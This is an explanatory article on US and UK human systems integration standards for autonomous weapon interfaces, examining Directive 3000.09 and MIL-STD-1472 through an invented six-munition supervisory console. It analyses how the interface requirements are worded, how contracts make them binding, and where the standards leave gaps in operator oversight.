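# Human systems integration standards for autonomous weapon interfaces in the United States and the United Kingdom

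## What are human systems integration standards, and how do they come to bind a weapon's designer?

Human systems integration (HSI) is the US practice of planning for the people who will operate, maintain and support a military system, from the first statement of what the system is for until it leaves service. HSI standards are documents that set out what this planning must include and what the finished equipment must be like. The UK Ministry of Defence calls its equivalent process human factors integration (HFI). Much of the equipment is ordinary, such as trucks, radios and cockpits, but the standards matter more for a weapon that can choose its own targets. The human-machine interface (the displays, controls, alerts and procedures through which an operator understands and directs a system) may then be the only way anyone can know what the weapon is about to do and stop it.

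The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 directive. The department has also been called the Department of War since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), and both names appear on its documents. On 5 June 2026 the president, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gave the secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. No update was public by early December, so the 2023 version is still the latest public text.

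### Which weapons count as autonomous

The directive's categories turn on what the operator still has to do. The sophistication of the machinery is beside the point.

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further input from its operator. "Select" here means only identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. Russia's V2U drone may be a fielded example. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls the V2U fully autonomous. But it also says nobody has yet fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, so the example is uncertain.

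An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon whose operator can intervene and stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, even if the weapon has malfunctioned. One example is a gun that defends a crewed ship against a salvo of missiles. The missiles arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot, so the gun fires by itself while a sailor watches and can override it.

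A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. With a "fire and forget" missile, the usual example, the operator selects a tank and launches, and the missile steers itself the rest of the way. Such a weapon can be highly automated. Its software may find and track possible targets, rank the chosen ones and time the shot, provided that the operator decides which targets to engage. Some missiles lock on only after launch, and their classification depends on the crew using tactics that make it likely that only the selected target will be in view when the seeker switches on.

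The Department of Defense's glossary treats supervised weapons as one kind of autonomous weapon, so a weapon with an override button is still autonomous. People often describe these categories as a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, which is convenient but slightly wrong. The Congressional Research Service does so too, contrasting supervised weapons with autonomous ones. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Bondar and Mande want the update to widen the definition to include any software that can select and engage targets once activated, even if it only commands other weapons. The directive's interface rules would then also apply to a command system's screens.

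### An example console

An invented weapon makes interface requirements easier to picture. One trained operator at a console supervises six loitering munitions, small armed drones that circle over an area until they find a target to dive on. The operator has set the area, and the munitions search it for radar vehicles. When a munition's software classifies something as a radar vehicle, the operator has 20 seconds to stop the attack. If the operator does nothing, the munition strikes.

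This is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system. It is autonomous because the munition picks out the individual vehicle. The operator sends the munitions after radar vehicles, but this does not count as selecting the targets under the directive's glossary. A "specific target group" must be a discrete group, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, not a general class or type of target, and "any radar vehicle in this area" is a class. The stop control makes the system operator-supervised, assuming 20 seconds is enough for the operator to step in.

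A small change would make the same hardware semi-autonomous. If each munition needed the operator's approval to attack, instead of attacking unless the operator objected, the operator would be selecting every target.

The assumption about the 20 seconds is unreliable. If all six munitions find a vehicle at about the same moment, the operator has 20 seconds for six decisions, or a little over three seconds each. Whether a person can look at an image, doubt it and press the right control in that time depends partly on the screen, but also on who the person is, how much practice they have had and whether they are alone.

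### The seven domains

Schwartz, Handley and colleagues write in *Human Systems Integration*, an article in a systems engineering reference work, that most projects used to centre on the technology and relied on training to address the human side. The resulting systems were hard to use and maintain, which raised staffing and training costs and the risk of catastrophic loss. The US Army was among the first to respond, with its MANPRINT (Manpower and Personnel Integration) program in 1986. The rest of the Defense Department later adopted the approach, as did other militaries and civilian agencies.

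The department now divides HSI into seven domains, which it lists on the Department of War's *Human Systems Integration* page. Applied to the console, they come out roughly as follows:

- Human factors engineering fits the equipment to what people can see, hear, reach, remember and decide. The alert, the picture of the vehicle, the countdown and the stop control all belong here.
- Manpower is the number and mix of people. One operator for six munitions is a manpower decision.
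- Personnel is about which people: the aptitudes, skills and experience that the job demands, and whether the service has enough people who possess them.
- Training supplies the knowledge and practice that those people lack when they arrive, and keeps both from fading.
- Safety and occupational health deals with features of the design that lead to accidents, injury or chronic illness. Noise is a common problem.
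- Force protection and survivability covers the crew's chances under attack. It also takes in the risk of fratricide, which for the console would mean a munition diving on a friendly radar.
- Habitability is living and working conditions, such as light, heat, space, food and somewhere to sleep.

The interface belongs mainly to the first of these domains, human factors engineering, which Schwartz and colleagues describe as focused on designing human interfaces. They warn against mistaking it for HSI as a whole. A decision in one domain can undo the work in another. For example, a dense display may serve an operator well after months in a simulator, but the same display becomes a bad one if the service shortens the course or starts to recruit people with less experience. The interface requirement in Directive 3000.09 reflects this dependence, since it calls for an interface that "trained operators"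 can readily understand.

For the same reason, HSI specialists speak of a "total system". *Human Systems Integration (HSI)*, a teaching page from the Defense Acquisition University (DAU), which trains the department's buyers and engineers, includes the users, their training and the training devices in the total system along with the equipment. Schwartz and colleagues give the example of an air defence radar, for which the key measure might be the probability that it detects a target. That probability depends on both the radar's resolution and the operator's ability to identify what is on the screen, so a test of the radar alone would leave out the operator's contribution.

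The official goal of HSI is to get the best total performance at the lowest cost of ownership. That goal does not settle how much of the decision to attack should rest with a person. Directive 3000.09 has a different aim, which is to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The two aims are often compatible, since an operator who misreads the screen undermines both, but they can conflict. For example, a longer countdown would give the console's operator more time to judge but also give the radar vehicle more time to drive off.

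### Five kinds of document

The person who draws the console's screen works for a company, and most of the relevant documents have someone else as their addressee.

| Kind | Example | What it contains | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Directive 3000.09 | Policy from the top of the department | The department's own offices, services and commands |
| Instruction | Instruction 5000.95, on HSI in acquisition | Policy and duties in one field | The same bodies, in this case mainly the managers of weapon programs |
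| Design standard | MIL-STD-1472 | What the equipment must be like | A company whose contract cites it |
| Process standard | MIL-STD-46855A, SAE6906A | What analysis, planning and testing the company must do | A company whose contract cites it |
| Guide | HSI Guidebook | Best practice | Nobody |

Directives and instructions are orders the Department of Defense gives itself. According to an older summary of its rules, the *5025 01 Change Summary*, the secretary or deputy secretary makes policy in directives, and senior officials below them make it in instructions. The current rules are in the Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), in force since January. Directive 3000.09 opens by listing the bodies it applies to, which include the secretary's office, the military departments, the combatant commands and every other organisation within the department, but no companies.

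The Department of Defense likewise places the duty to design understandable interfaces on the secretaries of the military departments, the commander of US Special Operations Command and the directors of the defence agencies. If a company builds a confusing console, the service that bought it may well have breached the directive, but the company has not.

Congress has also assigned responsibility for HSI to an official. Section 902 of Public Law 116-92, as quoted in a Department of Defense briefing, makes the secretary responsible for coordinating and managing HSI across the department's acquisition programs.

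The Department of Defense, by contrast, writes standards with suppliers in mind. Its standard for writing standards, *MIL-STD-962D*, recognises five types, two of which concern the console. "Design criteria standards", or design standards, set criteria that developers must follow in the equipment itself. "Standard practices", or process standards, specify how to carry out a technical or managerial job. A design standard might govern how conspicuous the console's alert has to be, while a process standard might require the company to analyse the operator's tasks before designing the alert.

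The Department of Defense allows a standard practice only for work that it at least sometimes buys from commercial firms. For work that only its own staff do, it uses directives, instructions, manuals and handbooks. *SAE6906 Standard Practice for Human Systems Integration* (2019, since revised as SAE6906A), a process standard from the engineering society SAE International, follows the same division. It covers the human systems integration work of main contractors and subcontractors and leaves the government's share to a handbook.

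### How a standard gets into a contract

Whether a provision in a standard is binding depends on its verb. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-962D* requires writers to use "shall" for binding provisions in the two sections that hold the requirements. "Should" is for guidance, and *MIL-STD-961E*, the department's companion document for product specifications, tells writers to watch this distinction carefully. Suppose a standard contained the sentence "The console shall sound an alert when the countdown begins." A company working under that standard would have to provide the sound. If the sentence used "should" instead, the company could weigh the advice against the cost and leave the alert silent.

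Even a "shall" requirement in a military standard binds a company only when a contract cites it, because the standard is not itself a law. The Department of Defense intends its standards as requirements that buyers can use in acquisition. If the contract for the console does not cite MIL-STD-1472, the company may disregard every "shall" in that document and still fulfill the contract.

This is why DAU advises putting requirements for HSI work in the contract and its statement of work, which lists what the company has to do. DAU uses "should" both in this advice and in telling a program's systems engineer to apply MIL-STD-1472 and MIL-STD-46855. Its page is teaching material and cannot bind the program office, whose duties come from other sources.

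Buyers can tailor a standard cited in a contract, which means choosing which of its requirements apply. The rules reproduced in PPI's *MIL STD- Defense Standards Format and Content* require writers to structure every standard with tailoring in mind. Tailoring lets the buyer of a handheld radio leave out rules about the layout of a ship's control room. It also lets a hurried program office strike out the paragraphs on alarms, and the company then does not have to meet them. The rules also favour requirements that describe a desired outcome over ones that prescribe a procedure, which gives companies room to find their own solutions but leaves testers with more to dispute.

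SAE6906 lists other standards, and a company that follows it should use the latest version of each unless the contract names a particular revision. Two similar consoles built under different contracts may therefore have to meet different versions of the same standard.

*MIL-STD-961D*, an older edition of the Department of Defense's rules for specifications, cautions writers that only "first tier" references, those cited in the specification itself, bind a contractor. If the console's specification cites a design standard that in turn cites a document on warning sounds, the contractor is bound by the design standard but not by the document on sounds. A buyer who cares about the sounds has to write them into the specification directly.

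## What does Directive 3000.09 require of the interface?

Directive 3000.09 sets out its interface requirement in a single sentence, in paragraph 1.2.a.(3). The 2023 text requires the human-machine interface of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to be readily understandable to trained operators, give transparent feedback on system status, and provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating system functions. Other paragraphs repeat these words or mention interfaces briefly, but none adds detail.

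### The update that has not appeared

The update that the president ordered was still not public on 5 December 2026. The latest news on the department's plans for autonomous weapons, Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), does not mention a reissued directive. Congress might learn of a change before the public does, because a 2023 law gives the secretary 30 days to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive and explain the reasons (Congressional Research Service, *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*).

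The White House memorandum gives few clues about what will happen to the interface requirement. It does not mention interfaces or use the phrase "human judgment". It requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. An operator with a clear screen and a working stop control has that ability, but so does an engineer who reads the logs the next morning and corrects the software. The definition therefore does not guarantee the operator a clear screen or a stop control. The memorandum also requires agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that an earlier order had already implied that the department would reassess its previous restraints. Nobody has said publicly whether the interface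 requirement is one of those restraints.

Future updates may come more often. The 2012 interface wording lasted ten years, but the president now wants a review every year. If a weapon takes six years to develop, the requirement could change several times before the weapon is finished.

The update could also settle who has to design the interface. Vincent reports that the planners of a new Autonomous Warfare Command are to confer with Congress by 31 December about giving it acquisition authority and powers like those of a military service. In the 2023 text, the Department of Defense gives the design duty to only one combatant command, Special Operations Command, and gives the others duties about using weapons but not designing them. If the new command bought its own drones, the general policy would still apply to it, but the design duty would not unless the secretary added the command to the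 list of bodies that have it.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The Department of Defense first issued the requirement in November 2012. A May 2017 amendment, which the department described as administrative, did not change the wording. The 2023 edition made two substantive changes.

| Part | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "informed and appropriate decisions" by operators in engaging targets | The same |
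| Understanding | "readily understandable to trained operators" | The same words, plus an example: showing which actions fall to the operator and which to the system |
| Feedback | "traceable feedback on system status" | "transparent feedback on system status" |
| Activation | "clear procedures" for trained operators to activate and deactivate functions | The same |

The 2023 edition also replaced "shall" with "will". This looks like house style, since the 2012 edition used both verbs for its policies and the 2023 edition uses "will" throughout.

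Officials presented the 2023 edition as a clarification. Garamone (2023) wrote in the department's own announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that the directive's core "remains unchanged". Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the policy, said that one aim was to make the language clear to people inside and outside the department, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023). An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, also found little change in substance. That seems right for the directive as a whole, but the two changes to the interface requirement do place new demands on designers.

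The example added in 2023 concerns the division of labour between the operator and the machine. A designer could have read the 2012 wording as a demand for legibility, meaning plain labels, familiar symbols and little clutter. If the example console displays "Radar vehicle, 14 seconds", every word is clear, yet an operator could think that the chance to approve the attack will run out in 14 seconds, when in fact the munition will strike then. The message "Munition 3 will attack in 14 seconds unless you press stop" removes that ambiguity.

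This kind of mistake is most likely on a weapon with both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous mode, because doing nothing permits the attack in one mode and prevents it in the other. The Department of Defense explicitly mentions such weapons in the 2023 edition. But the example begins with "such as", so a company may try to make its interface understandable in some other way.

The change from "traceable" to "transparent" is harder to interpret because the 2023 glossary defines neither word. In ordinary engineering usage, information is traceable if someone can follow it back to its source. If the console shows that munition 4 has broken off an attack, traceable feedback would let the operator, or an investigator a month later, find the sensor reading or command that caused it to do so. Transparent feedback would let the operator see what the munition is doing now and perhaps what it will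 do next. Under this interpretation, the main requirement changed from good records in 2012 to a good display in 2023.

The department probably made the change because "traceable" had acquired another meaning there. In 2020 the secretary adopted five ethical principles for AI. One of them, "Traceable", requires that relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology, with methods, data sources and documentation that they can audit. The 2023 edition sets out these principles in full, and using the same word for the operator's feedback would have caused confusion.

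The 2023 edition still requires records. A new line, just before the interface requirement, calls for technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can see into, audit and explain. Those personnel could be engineers or investigators, so the line does not entitle the operator to see anything on the screen.

"System status" could also mean several things. It could cover only fuel, position and radio link, or it could include how confident the software is that a shape is a radar vehicle. The glossary defines a related term, "operating state", as a variable or vector that reflects the status of the system, and the department requires testers to identify any new operating states that appear after a software change. The directive does not explicitly connect this term to the interface, but a careful designer could list every operating state and make sure that the operator can tell them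 apart. For example, if an update let a munition circle back after a miss and attack again, the console would need to show that.

The third part, on activation and deactivation, is the least demanding. It calls for clear procedures, which could mean a well-placed switch or a page in a manual, and sets no time limit. The procedures cover "system functions", so an operator could have a clear procedure for turning off automatic attack while the munitions stay in the air, or only one for grounding all six with a single control.

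All three parts concern the weapon rather than the target. Read literally, they could be satisfied by a console that showed the state of each munition perfectly but gave no picture of the target vehicle or the people beside it. Such a console would fail only the opening words, which give the purpose as informed and appropriate decisions about engaging targets. A designer who treats those words as a preamble will leave out the most important information, which is about the target.

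### Weapons and duties covered

The requirement has applied to semi-autonomous weapons since 2012. Under the 2023 edition, a semi-autonomous weapon without any autonomous mode is exempt from the senior review that some autonomous weapons need, but its interface must meet the same three demands. This is sensible because, in the version of the console where the operator approves each attack, no strike happens until the operator accepts a vehicle as a target, so a misleading image can lead straight to a wrong strike.

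With a fire-and-forget missile, the crew uses the interface mainly before launch. After launch, there may be no function that the crew can still deactivate. The requirement does not oblige anyone to build a missile that the crew can recall, so a clear procedure for switching off the seeker before launch might be enough to meet it.

The directive does not cover some equipment, including mines, unguided munitions, unarmed platforms and cyber capabilities. The 2023 edition also expressly excludes systems that "are not weapon systems", which the 2012 edition did not. This could leave out laptop software that ranks targets for a separate battery of guns, even though its screen may influence the decision to fire more than the guns' controls do. The CSIS analysts Bondar and Mande want the department to treat this sort of software as part of a weapon.

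Paragraph 2.9.b sets out the duties that put the requirement into practice. Item (6) repeats the interface requirement as a design duty. Under item (7), the same officials must certify that operators have been trained in the system's capabilities, doctrine and tactics, so that they can exercise appropriate levels of human judgment and follow the law of war. Under item (8), the officials must establish and periodically review training, tactics and doctrine, so that operators and commanders understand what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes. The Department of Defense had already listed these three duties together in 2012.

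On the example console, the service would make sure under item (6) that the label "radar vehicle" and the countdown are easy to read. Under item (8), it would teach the operator that the software sometimes mistakes a lorry with a dish on its roof for a radar vehicle, and that an enemy might fit dishes to lorries on purpose. The label would look the same in both cases, so only the training gives the operator a reason to doubt it. Under item (7), the service would then certify that the operator has been trained.

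Item (8) also partly fills a gap in the interface requirement, which covers "trained operators" but not commanders. The commander who decides to send the six munitions may never look at the console, yet under the general policy both commanders and operators should exercise judgment. The duty to make sure that commanders understand the weapon concerns training and doctrine, and no paragraph requires commanders' mission-planning tools to be readily understandable.

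The certificate under item (7) covers only whether operators "have been trained". The service could truthfully certify an operator who completed the course but still misreads the countdown, unless the training included a test on the console.

### A requirement without a number

The directive does not specify how quickly operators must grasp a "readily understandable" display, what error rate is acceptable, or what proportion of operators must succeed. Suppose 17 of 20 trained operators correctly explain what munition 3 is about to do. Because the paragraph sets no threshold, the company could call this a success, while a tester could object that the other three operators would have let a strike go ahead by mistake.

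The department does seem to have recognised the general problem. The 2023 edition makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "concrete, testable requirements" for all the non-AI parts of these weapons, and for working with the chief digital and AI officer on testable requirements for the ethical principles. Neither duty appears in the 2012 edition. But an interface does not fit neatly under either duty. The size and position of the stop control do not involve AI. A figure such as "87% likely to be a radar vehicle" comes from the AI, but the decision to display it is an ordinary design choice.

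The word "trained" creates a different difficulty. Operators need some training, but the directive does not limit how much, and the service responsible for the interface also decides on the training. If operators keep misreading the countdown in trials, the service can pay for a new display or add a week to the course. The extra week will usually be cheaper late in a project, and the directive permits it. Only the word "readily" counts against this, since an interface that people can follow only after long drilling is hardly readily understandable. How strictly the service must meet that standard will depend on who checks the interface.

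The directive's references do not include an interface standard either. Of the 15 entries in the 2023 list, the only military standard is MIL-STD-882E, on system safety. The list omits MIL-STD-1472, MIL-STD-46855A and Instruction 5000.95, the department's policy on HSI in acquisition.

The paragraph just before the interface requirement lists what the department wants from hardware and software. The first item is system safety, protection against tampering, and cybersecurity, "in accordance with" an instruction and MIL-STD-882E, while the second is appropriate "human-machine interfaces and controls", with no document named. The 2012 edition cited no military standards, and in 2023 the department added one for safety but not for the interface.

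The directive links the interface to the safety standard indirectly. Its glossary lists human error and "faulty human-machine interaction" among the causes of failure, and the military departments must design weapons to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. A safety engineer could therefore treat a confusing countdown as a hazard. This brings the worst interface problems into a formal process but does not specify how the company should design the screen.

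Other policies and the contract can still require the company to meet human factors standards for an autonomous weapon. A program manager who wants to reject a poor display needs one of those documents, because the directive describes the interface only in general terms.

### Should the wording stay general?

The best reason for general wording is the variety of weapons it must cover, including a missile on a fighter jet, a gun that defends a ship, a swarm of small drones, and a jammer that does no physical damage. A rule that an operator must have ten seconds to respond would be generous for some of these but unworkable for a gun facing a salvo of missiles. Detailed rules also go out of date, and the department took ten years to revise this directive. A policy document can reasonably state the aim and leave the details of interface design to specialists. Horowitz took a similar view of the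 directive as a whole before the 2023 revision. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* reports that he said its "fundamental approach" remained sound.

Critics reply that a requirement is of little use if no one can show that a weapon has failed it. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, has objected to vague terms in the directive. The objection is especially strong for the interface requirement because the military service that designs the interface also sets the training and has an interest in fielding the weapon. Because the directive sets no numerical threshold, the service can nearly always interpret "readily understandable" so that its own console passes.

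The variety of weapons is a good reason for the directive not to set a single time limit or error rate, but it does not justify citing no human factors standard at all. Weapons differ just as widely in what makes them dangerous, and the department still cites MIL-STD-882E for all of them. This works because MIL-STD-882E is a process standard, so the result can depend on the weapon. A process standard for human factors could do the same for interfaces. It might require the company to analyse the operator's tasks, set its own measurable targets for each console and test the console against them.

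Citing a standard in the directive would not make the directive binding on the company, and a program office could still tailor the standard until little of it remained. But the office would then have to explain what it had removed, which is harder to do unnoticed than interpreting an adjective generously.

### Understanding the weapon and judging its use

The interface requirement serves the directive's larger policy on "appropriate levels of human judgment". This policy does not require a person to approve each attack, though people often think it does. CSIS pointed out before the 2023 revision that the directive has no requirement for a human in the loop, and the 2023 edition did not add one. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a defence official nonetheless told a news outlet in June 2026 that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the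 loop".

The Congressional Research Service (2026) more accurately interprets human judgment as broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. A person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate by itself. Before formal development, officials conducting a senior review check that a weapon's design allows for human judgment. In 2023 the department made a small addition specifying that this means judgment in the "planning and employment processes" for the weapon, which is consistent with this interpretation.

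On this account, much of the judgment about the example console may already be over when the first alert sounds. Someone has decided that the area contains enemy radars and few civilians, that six munitions are enough, and that the search should end after an hour. Those decisions could satisfy the policy even if the operator never touched the stop control. Whether they do depends on the meaning of "appropriate", which the glossary does not define. Supporters of the term can say that a ship under missile attack and a patrol over a town need different amounts of human involvement. Critics can answer that the department decides what is appropriate each time, leaving outsiders no fixed standard by which to challenge it.

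Either way, an operator needs more than an understandable interface. In the earlier case where all six munitions find a vehicle at once, an operator who takes eight seconds to examine each image properly finishes two decisions in 16 seconds but can't finish a third before the countdown ends at 20. The other four munitions then strike without anyone having judged their targets, even if the operator understood everything on the screen, including how little time was left.

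The operator's options matter as much as the time available. An operator might see that one of six target vehicles is parked beside a clinic while the other five stand in an empty field. If the console's only control stops all six munitions, the operator must either let the doubtful strike go ahead or cancel the five good ones too. The deactivation procedure is clear, but it does not let the operator cancel only the strike near the clinic.

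The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time and area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or obtain further input from the operator. The 2012 edition had a similar rule that mentioned only time. The rule creates an interface problem, because the operator may be busy with several other requests when a munition needs new instructions halfway through an attack.

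The weapon's behaviour when it loses contact with the operator matters even more. The directive's 2012 edition had an explicit rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms: if communications failed, the weapon was not to select and attack targets that an authorised person had not already selected. The 2023 edition omits this wording. The nearest replacement is a condition that exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review only if it has no autonomous mode. This probably covers the same case, since a weapon that started choosing its own targets when communications failed would have such a mode.

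The console is already autonomous, so the answer has to come from the definitions. The department lists degraded communications among the causes of failure, and the operator of a supervised weapon must be able to stop it even after a failure. If jamming cuts the link to munition 5 with 12 seconds left on the countdown, the operator can see the warning, understand it and press stop, but the signal will never arrive. The munition will then strike, because it proceeds unless it receives a stop signal. To keep the weapon operator-supervised, the designers would probably have to make each munition break off its attack whenever it loses the link, because a better screen would not restore the operator's ability to stop it.

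## What does MIL-STD-1472 require, and does it cover autonomy?

MIL-STD-1472, *Human Engineering*, is the Department of Defense's main standard for designing equipment around the people who use it. It contains measurable rules, such as minimum letter heights and maximum response times, which Directive 3000.09 lacks. It also has a section on automated systems, but its general rules for screens and software mostly assume that the user gives a command and the computer responds. The example console works differently, because its munitions attack when the operator does nothing.

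### Revisions and structure

The current edition of MIL-STD-1472 is revision H, the Department of Defense's *Human Engineering* (2020), published on 15 September 2020. Document sellers still listed it as current in mid-2026. EverySpec's *MIL STD 1400 1499*, a catalogue of military standards, dates revision D to March 1989, E to October 1996, F to August 1999 and G to January 2012. The department acknowledged in revision G that the standard had not had a thorough technical review since the late 1980s. Revisions E and F were therefore published without one, even though graphical screens and the web were becoming common in those years.

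The standard has more than doubled in length since 1999. Revision F, the Department of Defense's *MIL STD- Human Engineering* (1999), has 219 pages, revision G has 381, and revision H has 456. Revision H is more than two years older than the 2023 edition of the directive, so it could not reflect the example added in that edition, on showing which actions fall to the operator and which to the system.

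Revision G, the Department of Defense's *MIL STD- Design Criteria Standard, Human Engineering* (2012), applies to all military systems, equipment and facilities, except where it conflicts with separate rules for aircraft crew stations. The government should tailor it in each contract. If the government does not, the contractor should propose suitable tailoring for approval. The contractor may therefore be the first to suggest dropping a requirement it would otherwise have to meet, such as a rule about alarms.

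Most of the rules relevant to the console are in section 5.17, on information systems, whose 32 parts cover topics from menus to flashing symbols. Other sections deal with controls (5.1), audio signals (5.3) and automated systems (5.12). Astro UXDS is a kit of ready-made screen components for space software. Its *MIL-STD-1472 Compliance* (2022) reproduces section 5.17 of revision H paragraph by paragraph and records which paragraphs the kit met. MIL-STD-46855A, the process standard, requires designs to meet the applicable criteria of MIL-STD-1472, according to the text on eMilSpec.

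### Feedback and system status

Paragraph 5.17.9.1 requires feedback throughout the interaction, including status information and confirmation of what the user has entered. Every input must produce a consistent response that the user can perceive (5.17.9.3). Feedback must be explicit and informative (5.17.9.14), and the user must not need a codebook to understand it (5.17.9.14.1). All four provisions use "shall". If the console displayed "M3 ENG T-14", a tester could ask trained operators what it meant and fail the design if they had to look it up. This test is more definite than the directive's "readily understandable" standard.

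The directive does not define "system status", but paragraph 5.17.9.2 gives the phrase a narrow meaning. It requires that users have access to information about "operational modes and availability". The console would have to show whether munition 3 is searching, attacking or out of service, but not how confident the software is that a shape is a radar vehicle.

The wording of this paragraph became slightly weaker between revisions G and H. Revision G required designers to provide status information "at all times", either automatically or on request, while revision H requires only that it be "accessible", again automatically or on request. The change may be editorial, since information that appears on request was never in view at all times. But a company could now more easily defend a console that puts a munition's mode behind a menu. A tester could object under 5.17.15.1, which forbids a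 layout that hides critical data through scrolling or extra pages, but would first have to establish that the mode is critical data.

### Response times

The standard sets maximum response times for critical systems, such as fire control (5.17.9.5). In Astro UXDS's reproduction of the limits, a key press must produce a click or similar sign within 0.1 seconds, and an error message must appear within 0.2 seconds. The system may take up to 2 seconds to rescale an image that is readily accessible on a host computer, and up to 10 seconds to update an image if it has to open a file on the host.

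These limits are long compared with a 20-second countdown. If the operator asks for a stored picture of the same place from the previous day, the console can take half the countdown to fetch it and still comply. If all six munitions find vehicles at once and the operator zooms in once on each, the zooming could take 12 seconds, leaving eight seconds for six decisions.

The list of response times does not cover how long a distant machine takes to carry out a command. When the operator presses stop, the click within 0.1 seconds shows only that the console has registered the press. Under 5.17.9.12, the console must also report the outcome when a process ends or the system aborts it, so the operator would eventually learn that munition 3 had broken off, but that paragraph sets no deadline for the report. For remotely handled automated systems, the standard refers designers to section 5.12.

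Another rule is that a standard time-sensitive action, including the computer's delays, must take people no longer than it does on an equivalent existing or earlier system (5.17.9.6). This is one of the few provisions that cover the operator and the machine together, and a tester could check it with a stopwatch. The rule would help if the console replaced an earlier one, but a new kind of weapon may have no equivalent, in which case the rule sets no limit.

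### Alerts and changing numbers

Section 5.17 lets designers decide whether to use sound ("may", 5.17.7.2.5) and refers them to section 5.3 for the situations that call for it. When a console uses sound with a display, the sound must supplement the visual signal (5.17.7.2.6) and direct the user to the right display (5.17.7.2.7). A single buzzer for all six munitions would therefore be a poor design unless the screen showed which munition had set it off.

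The rules on flashing symbols are much more specific:

- Designers should use flashing only for events critical to the mission (5.17.27.1).
- A display can have no more than two flash rates, and the faster one must signal the more critical information.
- The slower rate must be at least 0.8 flashes a second and the faster one no more than 5, with a difference of at least 2 between them.
- Text that the user has to read must not flash (5.17.27.5).

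With only two flash rates, the console cannot use flashing to rank six countdowns. It could flash the most urgent munition quickly and the other five slowly, but it would need another way to show the order of those five.

A countdown could instead be shown as numbers, and the standard has rules for those too. A value that the user must read reliably cannot change more than once a second (5.17.22.1.1.1), so the countdown should show whole seconds, not tenths. When a task requires both an exact figure and a comparison between quantities, the display must combine digits with a graphic (5.17.14.3.4). An operator with six countdowns needs to know the exact time left on each and see quickly which will run out first, so the display would need a number and a shrinking bar for each. Letters and symbols must span at least 10 minutes of arc, a measure of apparent size, and should span at least 15 (5.17.18.2).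 For an operator 70 centimetres from the screen, the required minimum is about 2 millimetres and the recommended minimum is about 3.

Following these rules would make a console easier to use. But each rule applies only after the designer has decided to show the information, so a console with no countdown would comply with every rule about how to display one.

### Stopping an attack

MIL-STD-1472 requires the user to acknowledge any entry with irreversible or potentially destructive consequences before the system carries it out (5.17.10.6). If the entry is a typed command, the system must also display the consequences first, so that the user can cancel (5.17.2.1.11).

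These rules suit the semi-autonomous version of the console, where the operator approves each attack. Approval is an entry with irreversible consequences, so the console must ask the operator to acknowledge them. In the autonomous version, the operator makes such an entry only when sending the munitions into the area, which may be an hour before any of them finds a vehicle. The strike itself happens because the operator has entered nothing, so 5.17.10.6 does not apply to it.

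Paragraph 5.17.10.10 could fill some of this gap. It requires that the user be able to stop a control process "at any point in a sequence" and return to an earlier step to cancel an error or make a change. Read broadly, this requires a stop control that works throughout the countdown and even during the dive. But the heading calls the function a multi-level "undo", which suggests the steps of a software procedure. A company could argue that a munition's attack is not a control process in this sense.

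One general rule might even make the stop control worse. If an abort will erase data that the user has entered, the system must prompt for confirmation (5.17.13.4). That is sensible for an office form, but suppose that stopping munition 3 on the console also erased the search area the operator had drawn for it. Taken literally, the rule would require the operator to confirm the stop while the countdown continued. The program office could tailor the rule out for the stop control, or the designers could keep the search area after a stop so that the rule didn't apply. Somebody would have to notice the problem first, because a company that followed the standard mechanically would add the confirmation prompt.

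Under MIL-STD-1472, designers should not put frequently needed functions in submenus (5.17.3.1.2.3), and they must provide a direct way to call up frequently used options (5.17.3.2.9). Neither rule clearly keeps a stop control out of a submenu, because an operator might press it only once a month. Designers must also put critical displays in the best part of the user's view or highlight them (5.17.15.8.3), but that rule does not mention controls.

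### Workload and pace

Paragraph 4.1 of revision F required designs whose workload and time limits did not exceed the operator's capabilities. Under such a rule, six decisions in 20 seconds would be a design fault if operators could not make them properly, however clear the screen was. Section 5.17 of revision H addresses workload less directly. An interface must be compatible with the work and the "cognitive processes" of its users (5.17.1.2), and it should minimise conditions that degrade performance or contribute to error (5.17.1.3). The provision on error is the more useful of the two, but it is a recommendation ("should"), not a requirement, and neither provision sets a numerical limit.

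The data entry rules are stricter about pace, requiring the user, not the system, to control it (5.17.4.2). The user must complete each entry with an explicit action, such as pressing Enter (5.17.4.7). Even when the computer fills in a default value, such as today's date, the standard provides for the user to accept it with a keystroke (5.17.20.2.3).

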